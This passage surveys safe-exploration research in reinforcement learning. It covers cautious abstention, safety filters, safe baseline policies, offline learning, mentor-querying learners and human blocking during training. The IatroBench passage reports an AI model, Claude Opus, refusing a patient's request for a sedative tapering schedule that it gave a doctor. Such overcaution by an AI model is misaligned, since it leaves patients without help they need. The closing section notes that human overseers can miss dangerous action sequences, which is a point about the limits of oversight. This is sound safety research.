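Between these two extremes, some days are familiar enough that a mistake would be tolerable. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a *trusted region* around the familiar conditions, with a radius of ln T, the natural logarithm of the length of the run. Outside this region, the learner always abstains. Inside it, the algorithm divides the space into small cubes and tracks the average result of the flights in each one. To this average it adds an allowance for noise, which shrinks as flights accumulate, and another for differences within the cube. The learner flies as long as the total is at least zero. If the total falls below zero, flying there does harm even by a generous estimate, and the learner never flies in that cube again.

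With one measurement, L equal to 1 and a million days, the radius is about 13.8, each cube is an interval 0.01 wide, and there are about 2,800 of them. The worst flight inside the region loses about 13, which is small compared with the million that the learner might earn in total.

The learner is cautious only about distance. Inside the region, it treats every cube as safe and keeps flying until the record proves harm. As with the recoverable dangers in the previous section, mild harm takes longest to identify, so the algorithm limits total loss but may commit many violations.

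Its expected regret is at most on the order of (L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1), where σ² measures the noise, plus T times the probability that a day falls outside the region. The first part is the regret from learning inside the region, and the second is the regret from staying on the ground outside it, which is at most 1 per day. If the conditions on each day are independent draws from one fixed distribution, both parts grow more slowly than T.

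The time needed to learn rises steeply with n, because the number of cubes multiplies with every added measurement and the algorithm learns about each cube separately. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the average regret falls to 0.1 after 10^(n+2) days, which is a thousand days with one measurement and a trillion with ten. With the logarithms included and every constant set to 1, the bound for one measurement is no better than always staying on the ground until about 25 million days have passed. For two measurements, this takes about 10^20 days. The proof shows that cautious learning is possible in principle, but it guarantees almost nothing for a system that relies on a camera, because a single image contains millions of numbers.

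Liaw and Plaut's simulations were more encouraging, though they used only one measurement and artificial data. They compared the algorithm with always acting, always abstaining, and a standard algorithm that explores without regard to danger, over runs of up to 500,000 rounds. In two of the four set-ups, acting was always good. In the other two, the reward was 1 minus the distance from familiar conditions, so acting was beneficial only close to them. Very unfamiliar inputs were extremely rare in some set-ups and fairly common in others.

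The cautious algorithm did well in all four set-ups. The standard algorithm did well in three but failed badly in the fourth, where unfamiliar inputs were common and acting on them was harmful. In that set-up, about 5% of inputs would fall outside a trusted region set for 500,000 rounds, and a learner that always abstained would forgo about 0.28 per round. Liaw and Plaut did not compare their algorithm with other cautious ones because they found none that fitted the same model.

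The guarantee depends on knowing L in advance. If the true L is ten times the assumed one, a flight at the edge of the region can lose ten times as much as the learner allows for. The guarantee also requires similar inputs to have similar results, and often they don't. Two pictures of a school bus may differ only in whether a small red light is on, yet driving past is legal when the light is off and dangerous when it is on.

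Liaw and Plaut acknowledge a deeper limitation, which is that no single error in their model is irreparable. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of ten million. The trusted region therefore grows with T, because a learner that expects a longer run can tolerate larger mistakes. That is reasonable when the losses are money. But later successes cannot make up for a patient's death, and a longer run does not justify a greater risk on any one day.

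### When abstaining does harm

All of this assumes that abstaining is harmless. A drone on the ground usually is, but a car that stops in traffic may not be. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move* describes a driver who called the police after 50 minutes stuck behind two Waymo cars at a junction. That delay was mostly a nuisance, but in a letter to developers dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) reported that driverless cars had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and had driven into active emergency scenes. NHTSA blamed the cars' failure to recognise and respond to such scenes, not excessive caution, but a stationary car blocking an ambulance does the same harm whatever made it stop.

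Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on where the car is. Pulling over at the kerb delays a passenger by a few minutes, while stopping on a railway crossing could kill everyone on board. If the harm from abstaining is small and known, the model needs little change, because the learner can compare the outcome of acting with that harm instead of with zero. If abstaining might also be catastrophic, and the learner can't tell when, it faces Heaven or Hell again, with "act" and "abstain" as the two actions. It has to know where it can safely stop, and it can't learn that safely by stopping everywhere.

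Unfamiliar situations do not necessarily become rarer, either. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they had not been prepared for. Each new city changes the mix of situations, but Liaw and Plaut's guarantee assumes that the mix stays the same. Companies rarely leave a car to decide on its own whether to act or stop. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) describes driverless-car companies using remote human operators to guide vehicles through difficult or uncertain situations.

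In medicine, doing nothing is often the more dangerous choice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases, and variants of them, in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated each possible step by how much good or harm it would do. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing had the potential to cause severe harm in 37% of cases. The AI systems had that potential in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, so even the worst of them was safer than recommending nothing. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed. Doctors had already thought these cases worth referring, so doing nothing would probably look less dangerous among patients in general.

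A system can also withhold advice it is able to give. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave language models the same medical problems in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. One patient had ten days of a strong sedative left and a six-week wait for a new psychiatrist. Stopping such a drug suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused all five times to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times, with the warning that ten days was too short to be safe.

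Across the five models that Gringras could compare, answers to the patient versions scored 0.38 points worse for harmful omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. When an independent AI judge scored the answers, the gap was 0.22, and only 0.06 for Opus, which had graded its own answers in the first scoring. The two versions differed in more than who was asking. Gringras, a doctor, also wrote the cases specifically to set caution against helpfulness, so the results don't indicate how often such refusals happen in ordinary use.

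The two scorings also differed on what counts as harm. The independent judge found no such harm in 87% of the answers that the first scoring marked as harmful omissions. Two doctors who used the judge's scoring rules agreed with it about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the difference to the rules, which are lenient toward a refusal if it points the patient to help they can use. A patient who has a seizure after an AI system withheld advice may never appear in any count of AI incidents, whereas a car that drives past a school bus may get a citation.

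## Knowledge supplied in advance

A learner has to cause damage to discover a danger only when damage is its sole evidence. A developer can provide other evidence before the learner starts, and how far this lowers the violation floor depends on what the developer can supply. The constraint itself, including what leads to breaking it, helps most. A policy that is certain to respect the constraint helps somewhat less, followed by a single safe starting point with a limit on how quickly things can get worse around it. A record of past harm helps least.

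### Knowing the constraint and what leads to breaking it

If a learner knows exactly which actions are unsafe in every situation, it can avoid them from the first step and learn without causing any harm. Developers usually know which outcomes they want to prevent, but not every action that leads to one. For example, a car that has been told not to hit walls also has to know when a collision becomes unavoidable. At 20 metres per second, a car that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 40 metres to stop, so if it starts braking 30 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall.

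A *safety filter* uses this knowledge to check every action. The learner proposes an action, and the filter allows it unless it could lead to a situation with no safe way out, in which case the filter substitutes a safe action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter does not reduce long-run performance if it steps in only when it must. Many researchers have assumed that such filters hold learning back.

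Suppose a car can brake, coast or accelerate, and only accelerating is unsafe. The filter leaves braking and coasting unchanged and replaces accelerating with one of them. The learner therefore has exactly the choices that a safe policy has, so the best safe policy is still available to it. A stricter filter that also blocked coasting might remove that policy.

The proof compares the learner with the best *safe* policy and does not cover how quickly the learner reaches that policy. The filter also has to stay in place after training, because a learner that proposes an unsafe action experiences only the substitute action and so has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one.

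Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. The first filter simulated each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car would stop safely. It let through no violations in five runs of each of two tasks. The second used a learned danger score and let some violations through, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods. With either filter, the car ended up performing at least as well as with the unfiltered methods.

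The theorem requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. On a public road, another driver could always swerve into the car, so no situation would count as safe and the filter would allow nothing. So the developer first has to decide which disturbances to guard against and under what conditions the car may drive.

### A safe policy and a margin

Developers who cannot describe every danger often have one cautious way of doing the job. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how much that helps. The learner works in episodes, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies the constraint if its expected total cost per episode is at most a budget, τ. The learner is not given the costs, the rewards or the effects of its actions, but it is given a policy whose expected total cost, c₀, is below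 the budget. The difference, τ − c₀, is the *safety margin*.

Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed to bump into shelves an average of 0.5 times per shift, and its developer has a slow policy that averages 0.1, leaving a margin of 0.4. The robot uses its experience to estimate the reward and the number of collisions for other policies, and adds an allowance for uncertainty to both estimates. Unfamiliar actions therefore look more rewarding and more dangerous than the data alone suggest. The robot then chooses the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those with an adjusted collision estimate of no more than 0.5 per shift.

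At first, the allowances may be so large that no policy fits under τ, not even the slow one. The learner runs the slow policy anyway, because the developer has vouched for it, until the policy's estimated cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and τ, which is 0.3 here. That leaves a margin of 0.2 below τ for trying something new.

Suppose a faster policy could, as far as the learner knows, cause up to 2.3 bumps per shift. The robot can still use it on one shift in ten, chosen at random, because the expected number of bumps per shift is at most 0.1 × 2.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.5. Those shifts provide data, and if the policy turns out to be safer than feared, the upper bound of 2.3 falls and the robot can use the policy more often. The learner in the paper searches over all policies directly, but the proof relies on mixtures like this one.

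Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to one as the developer likes, every policy the learner uses over K episodes stays within the budget. The main term of the regret is of order √K divided by the margin, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as K grows.

A thin margin slows learning in two ways, as the table shows for the same robot. The learner must run the slow policy longer at the start, because the bound on that phase grows with one over the square of the margin. After that, it can use the faster policy less often.

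| Slow policy's bumps per shift | Margin | Bound on the opening phase, relative to the first row | First use of the faster policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 shift in 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 in 19 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 16 | 1 in 37 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 400 | about 1 in 180 |

The bounds are far too large to use as forecasts. With ten states, five actions and twenty steps per shift, the opening phase could last about five billion shifts even with a margin of 0.4, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

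"Zero violations" here also means only that the expected number of bumps stays within the budget, so the robot may still hit a shelf every other shift. A budget of zero would not help, because exploration needs a margin below the budget, and no policy can have fewer than zero expected bumps.

Liu and colleagues also consider a learner that is given the cost of a strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. It aims for a cost below the budget and raises its penalty on cost whenever its estimated cost exceeds that target. The gap between target and budget starts large and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of episodes. The learner may exceed the budget early on, but it later stays far enough below it to keep the total violation within a fixed limit, however long it runs.

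In that total, good episodes can cancel bad ones. If the robot exceeds the budget by 1 on each of ten shifts and stays 0.1 below it on each of the next hundred, the total is zero, but the later shifts do not help a worker it hit during the first ten. Xiong and colleagues do not allow such offsetting, so their lower bound of order √(ST) does not contradict the result.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation result to learners with several goals, such as speed and low energy use, and to limits on the cost of single steps. It also covers learners that know less than Liu and colleagues' first learner, which knows both a safe policy and that policy's cost. A learner that has a safe policy but does not know its cost can run the policy, estimate the cost cautiously and still avoid all violations. If the learner has neither, its total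 violation is bounded by a constant. Having a safe policy therefore matters more than knowing its cost. Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based driving controller with strict speed limits as an example of a safe policy that a developer might already have.

### Handing control back

These proofs apply to problems with a finite number of states and actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots that move continuously. The learner starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data, and can depart from it as long as it can still safely return.

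Before each action, the learner adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious estimate of the remaining cost if it takes the action and then follows the safe policy. Leaving aside the discount that the paper applies to later costs, suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has used 4. The learner goes ahead if the estimate for the rest is 5, but the safe policy takes over if it is 7, because the total would exceed the budget.

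The learner plans inside its own model of the world, where a run ends as soon as the safe policy would take over. From that point, the learner receives only the reward the safe policy would have received. This encourages it to find better routes that do not need the safe policy to take over.

Wendl and colleagues tried this on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safe policy came from a simulator. Over five repeats, the learner became about twice as good as that policy, and its measured collision penalty stayed within the set limit throughout training. Faster collisions were penalised more, so the limit still allowed some gentle bumps.

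The safe policy can also guide the learner's exploration. In a simulated task with a small target, Wendl and colleagues compared a safe policy that only braked with one that had already learned to reach a larger target. Both kept the robot within its safety limit, but the robot learned faster with the second. A robot that learned its task policy from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes with either safe policy.

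### Growing outward from a safe start

Sometimes the developer knows of only one setting that is definitely safe. The learner can start there, measure how far it is from danger, and try nearby settings that cannot be much worse. SafeOpt, a well-known method from 2015, works in roughly this way. According to Oh and colleagues, it models an unknown function and uses confidence bounds to judge whether untried settings are safe.

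Suppose a technician wants to find the best speed for a centrifuge whose vibration must stay below 10 units. The technician knows that vibration changes by at most 5 units for every 1,000 rpm. At 1,000 rpm the machine vibrates at 2 units, which leaves 8 to spare, so every speed up to 2,600 rpm must be safe. At 2,600 rpm the reading is 4, so speeds up to 3,800 must also be safe. At 3,800 it is 9.2, which adds only 160 rpm. Each step extends the *safe set* without breaking the limit.

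Suppose the machine vibrates dangerously between 4,000 and 5,000 rpm but runs smoothly above that. The technician will never discover the smooth range with this method. At 3,900 rpm, for example, the vibration must be at least 9.5, because it reaches 10 only 100 rpm later. That leaves at most half a unit to spare, which is enough to certify speeds up to 4,000 rpm but no further.

The same is true with any number of settings. Each measurement certifies as safe a ball of settings around the one measured, and if the assumed rate of change is correct, no ball contains an unsafe setting. Every certified setting is therefore connected to the starting point through safe ones. A region separated from the starting point by unsafe settings is never certified, even if it contains the best setting and the machine could jump straight there.

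Other knowledge can help a learner reach safe ground beyond an unsafe region. Engineers run some machines above a dangerous speed because they know from theory that the vibration falls again. A second safe starting point on the far side would also work. Liu and colleagues' learner avoids the problem because its budget for harm is an average, which allows a few trips across unsafe ground. Wendl and colleagues prove that their learner approaches the best policy, but they assume that the fallback does no more harm from any state than the best policy would, which in effect means that the fallback can cope wherever the best policy goes.

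Expanding the safe set also takes effort that may bring no immediate reward, since a learner sometimes has to measure unpromising places to find out what lies beyond them. Many earlier methods expand the set first and then look for a good policy. Wendl and colleagues' learner does both at once by treating uncertainty as a small reward.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to language models. Developers often train these models on people's judgments of their answers, to make them more helpful while limiting harmful output. Many methods guarantee only that the finished model meets its limits on harm. Chen and colleagues require every version to meet them, including the slightly altered versions created only to see how people respond.

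One method starts from a model that meets every limit with some margin, and assumes a cap on how quickly the model's behaviour can change as its parameters change. The training objective includes the logarithm of each margin, which falls toward negative infinity as the margin approaches zero, so training pushes the model away from the limits. The method also keeps each update small enough that it has only a small probability of breaking a limit.

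In the proof, the number of human judgments grows with ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷, where ε is the allowed shortfall from the best policy and d is the number of adjustable parameters. Even with ten parameters and a shortfall of 0.1, the second term is a trillion, ignoring constants. In an experiment on a language model, the method stayed within the limits throughout training, whereas a standard method repeatedly crossed them but came closer to the best achievable reward.

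### Learning from records

When there is no safe policy to start from, there may still be data from people or machines that have done the job before. *Offline learning* trains a policy entirely on such data. The learner causes no harm while it trains, but if the operators were careful, the data contains very few examples of harm to learn from.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, explain why a learner can misjudge danger when its records contain no accidents. Suppose an operator always stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The records then contain no collisions, so a learner may conclude that moving fast towards an obstacle is fine. The robot was still safe at the last recorded moment, but it would have crashed if the operator had not stopped it.

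Xue and colleagues removed all the unsafe data from the records for 17 simulated tasks and trained six existing methods on the rest. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed under a set limit. Each method was safe on between zero and three of the tasks.

They then added a written description of the hazard. A language model, told to be stricter than the description required, turned it into a program that labels situations as safe or unsafe. A second model, trained on the records, predicted where each recorded situation might lead, so the learner could recognise situations that were still safe but about to become unsafe. With these additions, three of the methods were safe on 8, 12 and 15 tasks, up from 2, 1 and 0.

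The safer policies achieved much less. For the method that rose from 0 to 15 tasks, the average score fell from 0.50 to 0.14, although some of the earlier score came from behaviour that broke the constraint. Learning also still involved some examples of harm, because Xue and colleagues used up to 100 unsafe samples per task to check the language model's program. Safety was worse without these checks.

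### The safety paradox

A learner that collects its own data can create the same shortage by becoming safer. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the "safety paradox" in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. The learner estimates how dangerous a situation is from how soon a violation tends to follow. As its policy improves, violations become rarer and their timing more variable. Yang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the upper bound on the error in this estimate then grows.

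Suppose a robot starts ten steps from a hazard, and each move takes it one step closer with probability 90% or one step further away. It reaches the hazard after 12.5 moves on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. A safer policy that moves closer only 60% of the time takes 50 moves on average, with a standard deviation of about 35. (The paper's own version of this example overstates the spread by squaring the distance, but the direction is right.)

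In 5,000 moves, the first policy reaches the hazard about 400 times and the safer one reaches it about 100 times. If the danger score is 1 at the hazard and 3% lower for each move before it, the typical error in the robot's estimate of its starting score is about 0.4% with the first policy and 6% with the safer one. A learner that misjudges danger may drift back into it. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a learner without their remedy still had bursts of violations late in training.

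One method adds a second policy that deliberately breaks the safety constraint while staying close to the first policy. Once about 95% of situations look safe, the second policy collects half of the data. Across 14 simulated tasks, this method had the fewest violations of the nine tested and nearly the highest reward. In one navigation task, the average number of unsafe steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09.

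Yang and colleagues intend this only for simulators, where violations do no damage. A hospital could not run a second dosing program that deliberately overdoses patients. For a system already in use, the paradox is a reason to keep old records of violations after a fix, because the improved system will produce few new ones. The paradox is less of a problem for a system that gets the constraint from a source other than its own violations.

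### Who paid for the knowledge?

Supplied knowledge can remove the floor on harm for the learner that receives it, but somebody may have been harmed earlier, depending on how people got the knowledge. Some knowledge can be gained without causing any harm. Engineers can work out a car's stopping distance from its speed and its grip on the road, and they can measure both without crashing. They can also detect danger from the centrifuge's vibration readings while the machine is still safe.

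In other cases, the violations happened earlier or somewhere else. Oh and colleagues trained their filters by trial and error in a simulator and counted violations only after that training. Castellano and colleagues' robot likewise learned its map of dangers from two million practice episodes.

Sharing knowledge of a danger can prevent a great deal of harm, even when the danger was discovered by causing damage. Suppose ten companies run similar systems with the same three unsafe actions, and only damage reveals which actions are unsafe. If each company must identify all three alone, together they cause at least thirty damaging events. If the first company to discover each danger warns the others before they run into it, three events are enough. The minimum is still one damaging event per unsafe action, but it applies to the whole group instead of to each company.

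### When the knowledge is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the supplied knowledge being true and staying true. Oh and colleagues note that a filter is valid only while the set of failures and the effects of actions stay the same. Suppose a filter assumes dry roads and allows a car to travel at 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres from a wall. On a wet road, where braking slows the car by only 4 metres per second every second, it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second, or 20 mph. A learner that trained with the filter may never have learned to leave more room.

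Liu and colleagues' learner has a less obvious weakness. Suppose the developer states that the warehouse robot's slow policy causes 0.1 bumps per shift when it causes 0.6, which is over the budget of 0.5. The learner leaves its opening phase only when its cautious estimate for that policy falls below 0.3. At a true rate of 0.6, that will almost certainly never happen, so the robot keeps running the unsafe policy. Its own data would make the mistake obvious, but the algorithm does not use them to check the policy it was given. If the true rate is 0.4, the robot stays within its budget but never tries anything new.

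Because the learner averages over everything it has seen, it is slow to detect changes in the world. Suppose an action has caused a bump 2% of the time over a million tries, and a new floor surface raises the rate to 10%. After another 10,000 tries, the average is still only about 2.1%. The learner's allowance for uncertainty is tiny by then, so it treats this wrong estimate as nearly certain. Giving more weight to recent data would help it detect the change sooner, but would also leave larger allowances for uncertainty and slow the learning.

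Safe-set expansion can fail at the first step if the assumed rate of change is wrong. If the centrifuge's vibration can actually rise by 10 units per 1,000 rpm, the first "safe" speed of 2,600 could produce a vibration of 18. A fallback policy fails in much the same way, because it takes over just when the learner is close to its limit. Wendl and colleagues found that a sufficiently cautious fallback could tolerate random disturbances absent from its training, but their proof still requires the fallback to be safe in the real environment.

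Knowledge can also become incomplete when a developer changes another part of the system. In the Waymo school-bus case, some of the cars that drove on had first stopped for the bus. A test that checked only whether the updated cars stopped for buses, and not whether they stayed stopped, could therefore have missed the fault.

If only damage can reveal that a once-safe action has become dangerous, the violation floor applies to that action again. Continued measurement can sometimes prevent this. Last year's list of safe speeds won't show that a centrifuge's bearing has worn, but a technician who keeps measuring the vibration may notice the wear while the centrifuge is still within its limit.

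## Asking a human before acting

Knowledge supplied in advance covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. A learner that can ask a person during the task can also get help with situations its developer never foresaw. Asking takes up the person's time, so a lot of the theory is about how rarely a learner can ask and still stay safe.

### A mentor at every step

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe a learner that sees an input at each step, such as a patient's scan, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. If it asks, the mentor chooses the action and the learner sees the choice. An action's *payoff* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The learner's *regret* is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe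 in 99% of runs and the learner in 95%, the regret is 0.04.

The learner never sees a payoff, so it learns only from the mentor's answers and not from trying actions. It also needs a way to apply the answer from one case to another, because real inputs are almost never identical.

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*, which means that copying what the mentor did for a similar input is almost as safe as asking again. If the system uses the mentor's action for one input on another, safety falls by at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two inputs. Suppose L is 0.01 per millimetre and a radiologist has decided that a 3 mm spot on a scan can wait. Making the same decision for a 3.1 mm spot then lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

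If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the two spots on either side of that point have to count as far apart. The learner doesn't need to know L, but it needs a measure of distance that separates such spots.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Even with this assumption and a mentor who is always safe, a learner that rarely asks can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero as runs get longer.

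The proof uses a world of many small, unrelated decisions. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a coin toss decided which. The mentor knows the result of every toss. With L equal to 1, the danger of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

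A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. It can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average danger of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving the run is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived. Knowing L and every input in advance would not help the learner.

With a million sections, a wrong action would be so mild that even a learner that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of survival. The proof therefore uses many more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than steps. This is possible only when questions become rare, so the theorem doesn't cover a learner that always asks on a tenth of its steps, though such a learner would never become independent anyway.

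### When the mentor's decisions follow a pattern

Most advisers' decisions follow a pattern, so a learner can work out many of them from a few answers. Suppose a radiologist orders a biopsy for every spot above a certain width, and the learner doesn't know that width. Each answer rules out some of the possible cut-offs, and the learner soon knows what the radiologist would do with almost any spot.

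Plaut and colleagues measure how learnable such a policy is by its *VC dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the set of candidate policies includes every possible combination of answers. For cut-off rules it is 1, because no cut-off sends a 3 mm spot for biopsy but not a 5 mm one. In the coin-toss world it is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the runs get longer. The positive result from Plaut and colleagues requires a known set of candidates with a finite VC dimension, and inputs that do not cluster too tightly on a few hard cases. A stricter measure of learnability covers inputs chosen by an opponent.

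The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. At most steps, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and finds the most similar past input for which the mentor chose the action that policy recommends. If that input is close enough to the current one, the algorithm takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random steps, however familiar the input, because it has no other way to discover that it has learned the wrong policy.

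With a million steps and one measurement per input, the learner asks the mentor at random on one step in ten and treats inputs as similar if they are within 0.0001 of each other. The random questions limit it to about 100 actions that differ from the mentor's. Each of those adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, because the mentor chose the same action for a nearly identical input, so the total regret is about 0.01. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, and set L and the range of inputs to 1.

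When each input includes more measurements, similar inputs are harder to find, so the learner has to rely on less similar ones. Each mistake can then be more dangerous, and the learner has to ask a human more often to make fewer mistakes.

| Measurements per input | Questions in a million steps | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
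| 3 | 370,000 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.5 |

Unfamiliar inputs account for at most about 10,000 of the 100,000 questions in the first row. The rest are random checks. Without these checks, the learner could in the worst case make a million mistakes of 0.0001 each, which would make a catastrophe almost certain.

### What the questions cost

If a mentor needs one minute per question, the 100,000 questions asked with one measurement take about one working year, and the 720,000 asked with ten measurements take about seven. Deciding every case in person would take about ten years. The learner therefore saves its mentor nine-tenths of the work with one measurement, but little more than a quarter with ten. With ten measurements, the guarantee still allows about an even chance of catastrophe.

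The share of steps on which the system asks a human falls very slowly as the run gets longer. Halving that share takes a run 64 times as long with one measurement, and about four trillion times as long with ten. The total number of questions keeps rising, so a company that enlarges its fleet may need more supervisors every year even though each vehicle asks less often.

Whether anyone can answer that many questions also depends on how often the system makes decisions. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes a million in 28 hours, so asking 100,000 questions in that time would mean one every second. A hospital program that makes one decision per patient might spread the same number of questions over several years.

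These are worst-case guarantees, and a real system could do much better. The relevant dimension is the number of quantities in the best description of a situation, which might often be small even when the system sees an image with many pixels. The learner in the theory also starts from nothing, whereas a developer could give a real system a record of the mentor's past decisions.

### When an action changes what comes next

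So far, the learner's only aim has been to avoid catastrophe. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, in which the learner must also earn reward. The learner never restarts and may never see the same state twice. Its regret is the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the reward the learner earned.

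The proof treats any departure from the mentor's path as a danger. Suppose that at each step, the learner's action leads to each possible next state with almost the same probability as the mentor's would. If the differences add up to 0.03 over the whole run, the learner has about a 97% chance of staying on a path the mentor might have taken. Even if leaving that path loses all the reward in the run, the learner's expected loss is about 3% of the total. In Heaven or Hell, the learner has no similar past input at its first step, so it asks the mentor, who takes it to Heaven.

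For a million steps with one measurement, the bounds are about 32,000 questions and a loss of about 32,000 out of a possible million in reward. With ten measurements, both bounds rise to about 534,000. The method asks fewer questions than the 2024 algorithm, but its bound on the added risk of catastrophe is higher (0.03 instead of 0.01 with one measurement).

Plaut and colleagues call the algorithm "not ready for practical usage". It requires a lot of computation and has to measure the distance between states perfectly. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

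### Other ways to use a mentor

A learner can ask far less often if it starts with a short list of possible worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a learner that can hand any decision to an adviser. The adviser must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that ruins long-term prospects and has at least some minimum chance of taking the best one.

Suppose a robot knows that one of two corridors ends in an open stairwell, and its adviser takes the left one. A sane adviser would never walk into a trap, so that single choice shows the left corridor is safe. In general, Kosoy's learner acts alone only if the adviser might have done the same under every hypothesis the learner hasn't ruled out. Because the learner needs the adviser only to find out what is safe, it can eventually do better than the adviser.

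With a planning horizon of a million steps, the system delegates on the order of 32 times and loses about 32,000 steps' worth of reward. But these estimates leave out factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, five actions and an adviser that takes the best action a tenth of the time, the regret bound guarantees nothing until the horizon reaches about 35 million steps, even if the proof's unspecified constant is 1.

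*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers infinitely many possible worlds rather than a short list. The agent takes the most probable worlds until they cover, say, 95% of the total probability, then chooses the policy that earns the most reward in the worst of them. It asks its mentor when the mentor's policy might earn noticeably more than this worst-case reward, or when every option might earn nothing.

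Cohen and Hutter keep their agent safe using a twin world with an identical record, the same device that earlier proofs used to show what a learner cannot know. For any event that has never happened, such as a fire in a chemical plant, one possible world matches the real one until the event first happens, after which all reward stops forever. Until there has been a fire, no evidence can distinguish this twin from the real world. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore still considers the twin and assigns a worst case of zero to any action that starts a fire, so it does something else or asks a human. The developer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it.

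The chance that the agent ever causes such an event for the first time is at most the share of probability it ignores, divided by the probability it initially gave the twin. If the twin started at one in a thousand, the agent can ignore only 0.001% of the total probability to keep that chance to 1%. The guarantee also applies to welcome events, so a very pessimistic medical agent would probably leave the first use of any new treatment to a doctor. The calculations are intractable for all but very simple sets of worlds, so nobody could run the agent as defined on anything more complex.

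Mentee, the mentored agent that avoided the traps in Cohen and colleagues' grid test, asks more often when it expects to learn more from watching its mentor. It can learn only a finite amount, so the probability of asking falls to zero. In the test, it asked on about 7% of steps and earned more than its mentor, who avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts alone, it pursues the highest expected reward and may walk into a trap that it has misjudged.

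| Method | Assumptions about the world | Assumptions about the mentor | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Answers carry over between similar inputs | Policy comes from a known, learnable set | Almost as safe as the mentor, with questions on a shrinking share of steps |
| Kosoy | Finite lists of worlds, states and actions | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | Close to the best possible reward over long horizons, with few questions |
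| Cohen and Hutter | The real world is on a list that may be infinite | Policy is on a list that may be infinite | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and probably never causes a new kind of event by itself |
| Mentee | Any world that a computer could simulate | Policy is on a list that may be infinite | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, with no overall guarantee of safety |

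### Blocking actions during training

In all of these methods the mentor decides what to do. Human supervisors more often watch a system and stop it when it is about to do something dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out that relying on this is risky because a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one so complicated that the mentor would never have taken it.

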